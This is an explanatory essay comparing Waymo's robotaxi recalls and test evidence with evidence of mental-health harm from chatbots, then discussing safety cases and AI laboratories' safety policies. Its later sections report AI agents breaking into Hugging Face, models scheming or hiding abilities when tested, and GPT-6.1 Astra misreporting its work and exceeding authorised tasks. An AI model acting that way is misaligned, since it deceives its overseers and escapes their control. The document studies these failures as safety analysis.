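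The other recall of 19 November concerned a fault in how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand, and this fault did cause a crash. On 8 May, an officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from view, and the car drove into the junction and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November. The two recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

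On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked before the impact. The child had minor injuries and didn't need to go to hospital, according to the NTSB, which is investigating with NHTSA. One collision can't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around children. Over its whole record, the company had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 predicted from the human benchmark.

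### How both records can be true

The crash comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to make a separate comparison, so the 95% reduction in serious crashes is not evidence that its freeway service was safe. Mistakes on freeways also happen at higher speeds, and construction zones have people on foot.

School buses stop on surface streets, but illegally passing one rarely leads to a crash. If a fleet illegally passed 100 school buses a year, and each pass had a one-in-1,000 chance of seriously injuring a child, the expected harm would be 0.1 serious injuries a year. Waymo had about 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark over its whole record, so a risk of this size would barely change the total. The risk to children would still be real and avoidable, and it would grow with the fleet.

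Driverless cars can have a good average safety record and still repeatedly do something dangerous. But a list of violations is not evidence that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. A regulator could reasonably let Waymo continue on city streets while banning it from freeways, as California did.

Some problems with driverless cars don't appear in crash statistics. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarizes an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that San Francisco bus drivers recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo's cars. It also reports that the mayor's office now thinks robotaxis work well in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, told the magazine that delays take about 20 minutes to resolve on average.

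### What a test of each fix should have contained

Waymo mentions "successful validation" of the school bus fix in its recall filing but doesn't describe the validation. A good test has to show that the dangerous behaviour has gone, not just that the engineers have removed the cause they found. The fix dealt with cars that wrongly classified themselves as obstructions, but the January violation followed from the remote agent's wrong answer.

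For school buses, a test should have included:

- replays of every recorded encounter with a stopped bus, including those the old software handled correctly
- simulated variations with the bus ahead, oncoming or several lanes away, the stop arm partly hidden, and other drivers overtaking or honking
- staged encounters with real buses and real remote agents, some of whom deliberately give the wrong answer
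- parked buses with their lights off, to check that the new software doesn't block the road for no reason.

The test has to count a violation as a failure even when the car hits nobody, unlike Waymo's scenario catalogue, which scores collisions. Engineers should also withhold some cases from the people who write the fix, since developers can tune software to pass cases they have seen.

A photograph in Ekbatani's article shows Waymo testing its cars with Austin's school buses in December 2025, but by then the fix had been in service for weeks. Staged tests also can't establish a very low failure rate. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 encounters without a violation could still mean up to ten violations a day in a fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses each school day. Showing that the fleet would commit no more than one a week would take 15,000 encounters without a violation, which is realistic only in simulation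 or through close monitoring in service. Austin asked Waymo to keep its cars away from buses at school times, which would have been a sensible precaution while that evidence was collected.

The freeway test needed to combine the two causes that Waymo had identified, because a car may recognise cones on an empty road and still drive between them when a truck is closing fast from behind. Useful variations would therefore pair a closure with, for example, debris, a merging vehicle or a police car. Some closures should be missing from the map, because roadworks can start without notice. The test should also start the car inside a closed lane and check that it gets out safely, since the November recall covers cars that enter such a lane and keep driving.

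After that, Waymo could have tested the new software in real closures, with trained staff behind the wheel, before using it to carry passengers. It may have done some of this in June, but it began returning to freeways nine days after it started installing the update. In November it kept testing with staff on freeways outside California. California now requires evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

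No hand-signal test hid the officer from the car's view after it had stopped. Testers could have staged this with one van.

### Uber, Cruise and Tesla

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the crash as a completed investigation. Uber had not designed its software to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber stopped its tests for months and sold the self-driving business in 2020.

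Cruise, a General Motors company, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally safe after a crash, but here it added to her injuries. A test in which a person ends up under the car might have revealed the problem. California suspended Cruise's permits the same month, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

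Tesla has grown quickly but publishes much less than Waymo. According to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, and it claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since they launched in Austin in mid-2025.

That claim isn't comparable with Waymo's figures, because Tesla says only that its cars caused no injury crashes, while Waymo counts every injury crash its cars are in, whoever is to blame. Waymo's count of 183 would be considerably lower if it left out crashes that other drivers caused. The distance driven also matters. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's cities, a fleet would need to drive about 800,000 miles without being in any injury crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers.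 Tesla's cars may well have driven further than that, but outsiders can't check without a published figure for its driverless miles and a full count of its crashes.

Tesla has since launched the Cybercab, a car it designed as a robotaxi, in Austin. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation one day later. NHTSA can open an investigation without having found a defect, and one day of service is too little to calculate a crash rate.

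## Harm reported from conversations with dialogue agents

Nobody can calculate the equivalent of a crash rate for dialogue agents. Robotaxi companies must report serious crashes, but no similar rule requires chatbot developers to report every serious incident. Conversation also has no natural unit like the mile. One user may ask a single question about a medicine, while another talks to the same agent every night for months. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that mental-health risk in chatbot use usually develops over days or weeks, so a count of bad messages could miss much of it.

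The harm also happens outside the conversation, so a chatbot company may never learn that a user was hospitalized or died, whereas a car's sensors record a collision. Even if the company learns of the harm, the cause is hard to establish, because many people turn to a chatbot when they are already unwell.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column below applies OpenAI's percentages to ChatGPT's more recent total of 1.2 billion weekly users, so its figures are only rough estimates.

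| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

Some users appear in more than one row. In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

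OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like, had outside experts review its definitions, and estimated how often the signs appear in real conversations. It says it must accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.04% of users for psychosis or mania, more than half of the 0.07% of users flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI gives no error rates for the estimates and warns that they may change significantly.

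The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many of these people would have been suicidal even if they had never used it, and talking to it may have helped some of them.

They also don't show how often ChatGPT responded badly, which matters most for assessing its safety. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide in real traffic by 65%, but it doesn't give the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.8 million users in the suicide row received one relevant reply a week, there would still be 126,000 bad replies a week in the first case and 6,300 in the second.

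### Searches of psychiatric records

A year later, researchers were still using OpenAI's estimates for comparison. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for mentions of AI in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder, then read those notes.

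They found 28 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients whose notes described neutral uses such as finding recipes. The chatbot seemed to strengthen existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and to trigger symptoms in someone previously healthy in only three.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model's known tendency to flatter and agree with users could explain the timing, but many more people were also using chatbots by then, and clinicians had more reason to ask about chatbot use.

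Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search covering nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. The researchers found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. According to PsyPost, the most common problem was worsened delusions, with 11 cases. The notes of another 32 patients described uses that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or relieving loneliness.

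The percentages from these sources look alike, and Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's. The similarity means very little, because each percentage measures something different:

| Result | Who was counted | Out of whom | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 0.07% | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | ChatGPT users | One week |
| Denmark, 0.07% | Patients with any apparent mental harm from a chatbot | Psychiatric patients | Almost three years |
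| Vanderbilt, 0.013% | Patients whose psychosis a chatbot appeared to worsen | People receiving mental health care | More than three years |

Both hospital figures probably undercount the patients affected, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". But some of the patients could have become just as ill without a chatbot, and the Danish researchers say they have not shown a direct causal link. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the wider evidence on psychosis has not shown one either.

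Individual cases show why the causes are hard to separate. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. As the title indicates, the paper attributes the episode itself to substance use.

### Surveys and evidence of benefit

Surveys include people who never see a psychiatrist. In Perlis, Gunning and colleagues' *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), 32.0% of people who used AI daily had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9% of those who used it less often. After the researchers adjusted for age, income and other differences, daily users had 29% higher odds of such symptoms. The survey had 20,847 respondents, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

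Depression could easily be the cause of the AI use instead of its result, and Perlis and colleagues accept that their results fit this explanation equally well. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, another US survey, 35.3% of respondents used AI at least one day in a typical week to discuss or manage mental-health concerns, and people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety were more likely to do so. Perlis and colleagues also found no sign that heavier use went with worse symptoms among daily users. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored about 1.1 points higher on a 27-point depression scale, and those who used it several times a day scored about 0.9 points higher.

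What people use AI for may matter more than how often they use it. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between overall AI use and depressive symptoms. Students who used AI for companionship had slightly more symptoms, and those who used it to search for information had fewer. But students who used it for programming also had more symptoms, which suggests that these differences partly reflect which students choose each use.

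A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns the chatbot at random. Perlis and colleagues cite one that suggested a benefit from a chatbot trained specifically to discuss mental-health symptoms. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* also reports possible benefits from the purpose-built apps Woebot and Wysa, but describes the evidence as preliminary. These results show that a chatbot's effects can be studied with a proper comparison group, but they don't establish that general-purpose agents help, since developers designed those agents for many other uses.

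### Garcia and Raine

Lawsuits contain the most detailed public accounts of individual cases, but so far these accounts are mostly allegations and denials. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's free-speech defence at that stage.

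Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling went. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The distinction matters because product liability law does not cover services, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in court filings. The Garcia case settled before the court reached the merits, so the court made no finding about how the company had tested its app.

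Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Fortune (2025), they argued that his death was not an "unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of design choices. If they are right, OpenAI could have tested for the harmful behaviour before releasing the chatbot.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown significant risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that he had misused the product. The Decoder reports that OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively and filed the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either account.

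Even if the count of 100 referrals is correct, we can't tell whether the safeguards worked without knowing how many exchanges were dangerous. 100 referrals would be a much better record in 105 dangerous exchanges than in 500.

### Did OpenAI test GPT-4o for only a week?

Other families and users made the most specific allegation about testing in complaints filed in November 2025. They claim that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o to a single week so that it could launch on 13 May 2024, a day before an expected Google announcement. They also claim that OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses serious risks, later admitted that the process had been "squeezed", according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

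Times of AI reports that OpenAI has argued GPT-4o went through extensive mental-health evaluations before launch. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the Raine family's lawyer said OpenAI's November answer did not address the claim that the company had rushed the model to market.

The length of the testing period is a poor measure of how good the testing was. A company can run very many automated conversations in a week, and months of testing will miss a failure that nobody is looking for. If a court ordered OpenAI to disclose its test plans, they would be more informative, since they should show which behaviours it tested and how long the test conversations were.

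OpenAI had long-standing safety measures for suicide and self-harm, but it did not say until an October 2025 post that it would add emotional reliance and other mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. GPT-4o and the first version of GPT-5 came out before this change, although OpenAI may have studied these problems in GPT-4o by other means.

On OpenAI's new mental-health test, the August version of GPT-5 met the company's standard in 27% of cases, and the October update in 92%. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so these scores overstate the failure rate in ordinary use. They still support the critics, because they show that OpenAI could search for this kind of failure and correct much of what it found.

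### The 2026 cases

Sam Nelson, aged 19, died of a drug overdose in 2025. In May 2026 his mother and stepfather sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had told him a dangerous combination of drugs was safe. His stepfather called for more rigorous safety testing. OpenAI said that the version he used was no longer available, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. Withdrawing that version may protect current users, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI had tested its advice on drugs. Bad advice about drug combinations is easier to test for than most conversational failures, because medical databases already list many dangerous combinations.

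Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. In a June 2026 lawsuit, her mother alleges that Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times over 18 months, and that OpenAI never alerted her family or a crisis service. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. To test how an agent responds to a pattern across many conversations, developers would need simulated users who return repeatedly and whose history carries over.

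Mathias Habib, aged 15, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents say he had no history of mental-health problems and that ChatGPT reinforced troubling ideas about life and death over three months of philosophical discussion. They want children's access to ChatGPT restricted until its safety has been independently verified, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). He died after OpenAI had introduced its updated model, parental controls and age estimation, so OpenAI can't answer this case simply by pointing to those improvements.

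California has coordinated many of the suits in one proceeding in San Francisco. It began with twelve cases after a hearing in January 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and had at least 18 by June. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habib family, expects their case to be added, along with two from people recovering from psychosis that they say ChatGPT caused. The coordination order doesn't decide whether any of the allegations are true.

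On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, continue its suit against OpenAI alongside a state case brought for his mother's estate. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Seeborg decided only that the two cases were different enough to proceed at the same time.

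On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that it concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to children and vulnerable people. Eight more states filed their own suits on 14 October. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving its protections, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. The states rely heavily on consumer protection law, so part of their case concerns what OpenAI told the public about safety. They may win on that point without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted in October that the states had not yet proved their allegations in court.

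The number of lawsuits does not measure how common the harm is. Families sue only if they find the conversations and a lawyer willing to take the case, and people a chatbot has helped have no reason to sue.

### What incident collections can establish

Public databases cover a wider range of failures than court cases do. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with 3,754 records from two such databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They used product names, tags and title searches to find 950 candidates, then checked each against its news sources. They removed 255, including 52 in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. The remaining 695 incidents include chatbots that posed as licensed therapists and a coding agent that deleted a company's database.

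To see what their search had missed, the researchers checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found 23 more relevant incidents. At that rate, the search missed about 228 of the roughly 920 relevant incidents in the two databases, or one in four. All 23 fitted the 12 types of failure the researchers had already defined, which suggests that their list covers most of what the databases contain.

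Many other incidents are probably in neither database. One database had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but six were in both, so together they had 30. The first database included six of the second's 16, or three-eighths. If it includes the same share of all such incidents, the total is about 53. This estimate assumes that the databases list incidents independently. Both rely on news reports, so they tend to list the same ones, and the true total is probably higher.

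A collection like this can prove that a type of failure happens, and developers can turn each incident into a test. But as Wang and colleagues note, their counts describe the reported record, not how common each failure is in use. In 65% of the 695 incidents, a person was involved at every step, as in an ordinary chat. This doesn't show that chatting is riskier than letting an agent work alone, because many more people may have been chatting.

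Some entries are also wrong about cause. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor that uses AI-generated text, lists the Danish hospital study as an incident and states that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides. The researchers, however, say they did not establish a direct causal link.

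### What better data would require

Even a large number of deaths is hard to interpret without a denominator. Suppose ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users die by suicide at roughly the worldwide rate of 9 in 100,000 a year. That would be 108,000 deaths a year if ChatGPT had no effect. A 1% change in the rate, up or down, would change the total by about 1,080 deaths a year. A list of known cases can't show whether ChatGPT raises the rate, lowers it or has no effect, because the list would include tragic conversations in all three situations.

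Researchers would therefore need a comparison group, such as similar people who don't use the product or who receive an update a few months later. If 3 in 10,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, a study would need to follow about 5.5 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase in that rate. No single hospital could run a study this large, but a large developer working with national health registers might.

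Mandatory reports would reveal serious cases that never reach a court or a newspaper, but they would need a clear trigger. In a car crash, a deployed airbag is easy to recognise. A company that runs a dialogue agent can't easily tell which of its users has had a crisis, or whether its product contributed. A workable rule could require a report whenever a family, doctor or court tells the company about a death or hospital admission that may involve its product. Such reports would still be incomplete, and companies that made it easier to complain would appear to have more incidents.

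Linking conversations to medical records would let researchers answer more questions but would greatly reduce users' privacy. People tell chatbots things that they have told nobody else, and some might stop if they knew that researchers or officials could read them. Lawsuits can also expose users' private information. In the Raine case, OpenAI said its defence would have to include "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company acknowledges that such cases involve private information that requires sensitivity.

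A developer could publish some useful figures while exposing very little. For each version of a model, it could report how many conversations showed signs of a crisis, how many replies in a random sample broke the developer's rules, and how often its graders were wrong. An outside auditor could check the sample under strict confidentiality. These figures would give the failure rate, which OpenAI's 65% reduction doesn't provide, but they wouldn't show what happened to the users afterwards.

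## Safety cases and the decision to release

Before each release, a company has to combine very different kinds of evidence, from simulations to crash records, and decide whether the system is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat a safety case as specific to a given context. This matters because a good argument for safety on surface streets may not hold on a freeway.

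### The parts of a safety case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, with funding from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. Their format has three main elements: claims about the system, factual evidence, and arguments that link the two. The claim "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers divide it into smaller claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one.

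A hypothetical safety case for Waymo's school bus repair might look like this:

- **Top claim:** The updated cars do not illegally pass stopped school buses.
- **Context:** The claim covers one software release on surface streets in Austin, with remote agents available.
- **Argument:** The cars detect the bus and its signals, wait while the signals are active, and keep waiting if an agent gives a wrong answer.
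- **Evidence:** Engineers have replayed recorded encounters and staged new ones with real buses and agents.
- **Side claim:** The three parts of the argument cover every way in which a car could pass a bus illegally.
- **Recorded doubt:** All the staged encounters took place in daylight.

Bloomfield and colleagues note that engineers often omit side claims to keep a diagram short, although a real safety case has to state and justify them. The side claim would have mattered most here, because the January 2026 violation had a cause that Waymo's repair didn't address.

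Safety engineers call a recorded doubt about a claim a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a video of an updated car passing a bus when the claim is that it won't. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for the claim, such as a lack of night tests. Engineers can answer a defeater by finding new evidence or by narrowing the claim, for example to daytime driving. There is no settled method for quantifying the remaining doubts, so reviewers usually have to judge whether those doubts are small enough to accept.

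### UL 4600, a standard without pass marks

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products, including driverless cars. Underwriters Laboratories, a US standards and testing organisation, developed it with Edge Case Research. Koopman, who co-founded Edge Case Research, led the drafting. Waymo (2020) describes the standard as goal-based, meaning developers must show they have met its safety goals but can choose how.

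The standard requires a safety case and lists many hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate, a minimum number of test miles or a driving test that every car must pass.

This flexibility is sensible because a slow shuttle and a freeway truck need different tests. But the standard mainly requires a developer to state its threshold and reasoning, so a developer can follow it and still choose a threshold that is too low.

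### Waymo's twelve criteria

By the end of September 2020, Waymo's cars had driven only 74,000 miles without a driver. Even with no injury crashes in those miles, the upper limit on the injury crash rate would have been about 41 per million miles, roughly 11 times the human benchmark Waymo uses now. The company therefore had to rely on simulation, track tests and about 20 million miles of automated driving, nearly all with a trained driver on board.

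Waymo's method at the time covered the hardware, the driving behaviour and the operation of the fleet. For driving behaviour, Waymo checked whether the cars could avoid crashes, complete trips without a driver and obey traffic rules.

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, set out the twelve criteria that the company applies to new releases.

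| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have identified hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse, and reduced those above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that haven't |
| Collision avoidance | How the software compares with a model of an attentive human in conflicts that others start |
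| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | How often cars stop improperly, get stranded or hold up traffic |
| Rules of the road | Scores in groups of test scenarios, and violation rates for the most important rules |
| Vulnerable road users | All results that involve pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
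| High-severity risks | Performance where serious injury is likely, and how often new situations of this kind turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether managers have approved and followed up every remaining risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers in service and suspend it if necessary |

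Several of the criteria are mainly about whether staff have done the safety work properly, not how well the car drives. Such checks are useful, but even a thorough hazard analysis can miss a hazard.

Each testing method has an owner, who writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides whether to release. It also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after seeing a disappointing result.

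The board can approve a release with restrictions, such as excluding dense fog, limiting the fleet's total mileage or installing the software gradually. No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator rarely determines the decision, although single events have blocked deployments.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) claims that no autonomous vehicle company had previously disclosed its safety processes in this much detail. But Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. They argue that companies and regulators should first agree on which measures to use, then set minimum values together.

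Without knowing the targets, outsiders can't learn much from Waymo's later failures. The rules-of-the-road criterion should cover stopped school buses, and Waymo published that criterion about three months before it released the software that drove past them. The release may have met a target that was too lenient, or the tests may have missed the fault, and each problem would need a different remedy.

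### Aurora's public argument

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published its safety case framework as a tree of claims. Its top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- The vehicle drives safely in normal operation (proficient).
- It stays safe when a part fails (fail-safe).
- The company finds and corrects safety problems (continuously improving).
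- The vehicle withstands foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events (resilient).
- The company itself deserves trust (trustworthy).

Aurora's framework shows more clearly how the smaller claims support the conclusion, while Waymo's paper explains the decision-making better. Readers can check either for missing hazards, but they can't verify the claims because neither includes the full evidence.

Aurora announced in spring 2025 that it had completed its safety case for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. Weeks after the service began, the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, nevertheless asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, though it said safe operation didn't require this.

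### Nimrod and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet a few years earlier, but it missed this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

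The writer of a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe, and so is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that engineers should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that tries to refute the claim under review. This is a way to search for failures in the safety case itself. For the school bus repair, someone writing a counter-case could have asked what would happen if the remote agent answered "No" by mistake.

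Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases that engineers would use, and wanted to rename them "risk cases". Waymo has its safety case written by people who didn't develop or carry out the methods it describes. The owners of those methods check the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Separating the writers from the testers probably helps, but a reviewer inside the company may still feel pressure to approve a release. A counter-case is a stronger remedy if its writer's job is to find reasons not to release the system.

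### What AI laboratories publish

Besides system cards, many AI laboratories publish a frontier safety policy. In a typical policy, the company defines a dangerous level of capability, tests whether a model has reached it, and requires stronger safeguards if it has. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, counts twelve such policies.

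OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also focuses on catastrophic and systemic risks. A model can therefore stay below every capability threshold without anyone arguing that it is safe for a suicidal user.

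OpenAI now runs mental-health tests and can report the results in its system cards. These results could serve as evidence in a safety case, but there is still no argument connecting them to an acceptable risk in ordinary use, and no systematic record of the doubts.

For catastrophic risks, the laboratories come closer. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, group the possible arguments into four kinds:

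- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Control measures would stop it.
- The model is trustworthy even though it could cause harm.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities supports the inability argument. That argument doesn't work for ordinary conversation, because any capable dialogue agent can write a harmful reply. Its developer has to argue from control or trustworthiness instead, and both are harder to establish.

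*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches a more specific template. Scheming means that a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A developer could argue that the model can't scheme, that it couldn't do serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would work even if the model tried to defeat them. Each argument needs different tests. If a model can recognise a test and hide its abilities, for example, a low score is weak evidence that it can't scheme.

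### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that any frontier reinforcement learning run should continue only if it has structured safety documentation. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

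According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal includes penalising models during training for exploiting flaws in their tasks, testing containment by repeatedly trying to break out of the test environment, and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. Developers would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested and stop a run if the rate passed a set limit.

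Under OpenAI's proposed safety principles for training frontier AI, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The research leaders responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

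The veto helps protect against confirmation bias because one unconvinced manager can stop a run. Its value depends on whether managers can use it without damaging their careers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks the full proposal would be a large improvement but isn't sure it would be enough.

These guidelines don't cover releases to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Outsiders can't tell how closely these safety cases resemble those in aviation without seeing a completed one.

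### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. The model was less honest in tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done, and was more likely to go beyond the task a user had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

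According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model gave up on tasks less often. It would therefore have scored better on a test that measured only completed tasks. Jain said it is hard to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permissions.

In April 2025, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts, because the numbers looked good. In 2026, it had specific tests for deception and unauthorised actions, and it abandoned a planned launch because of the results. That decision is good evidence against the claim that companies ignore bad test results.

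The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI's standard is high enough. Comparing the new model with GPT-6 Astra can show that the new model is worse, but not that GPT-6 Astra was acceptable. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its threshold for outsiders to judge it. The failures also concerned agents doing tasks, so the decision is little evidence of how the company would treat a model that failed suicidal users.

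### A safety case for users at risk of suicide

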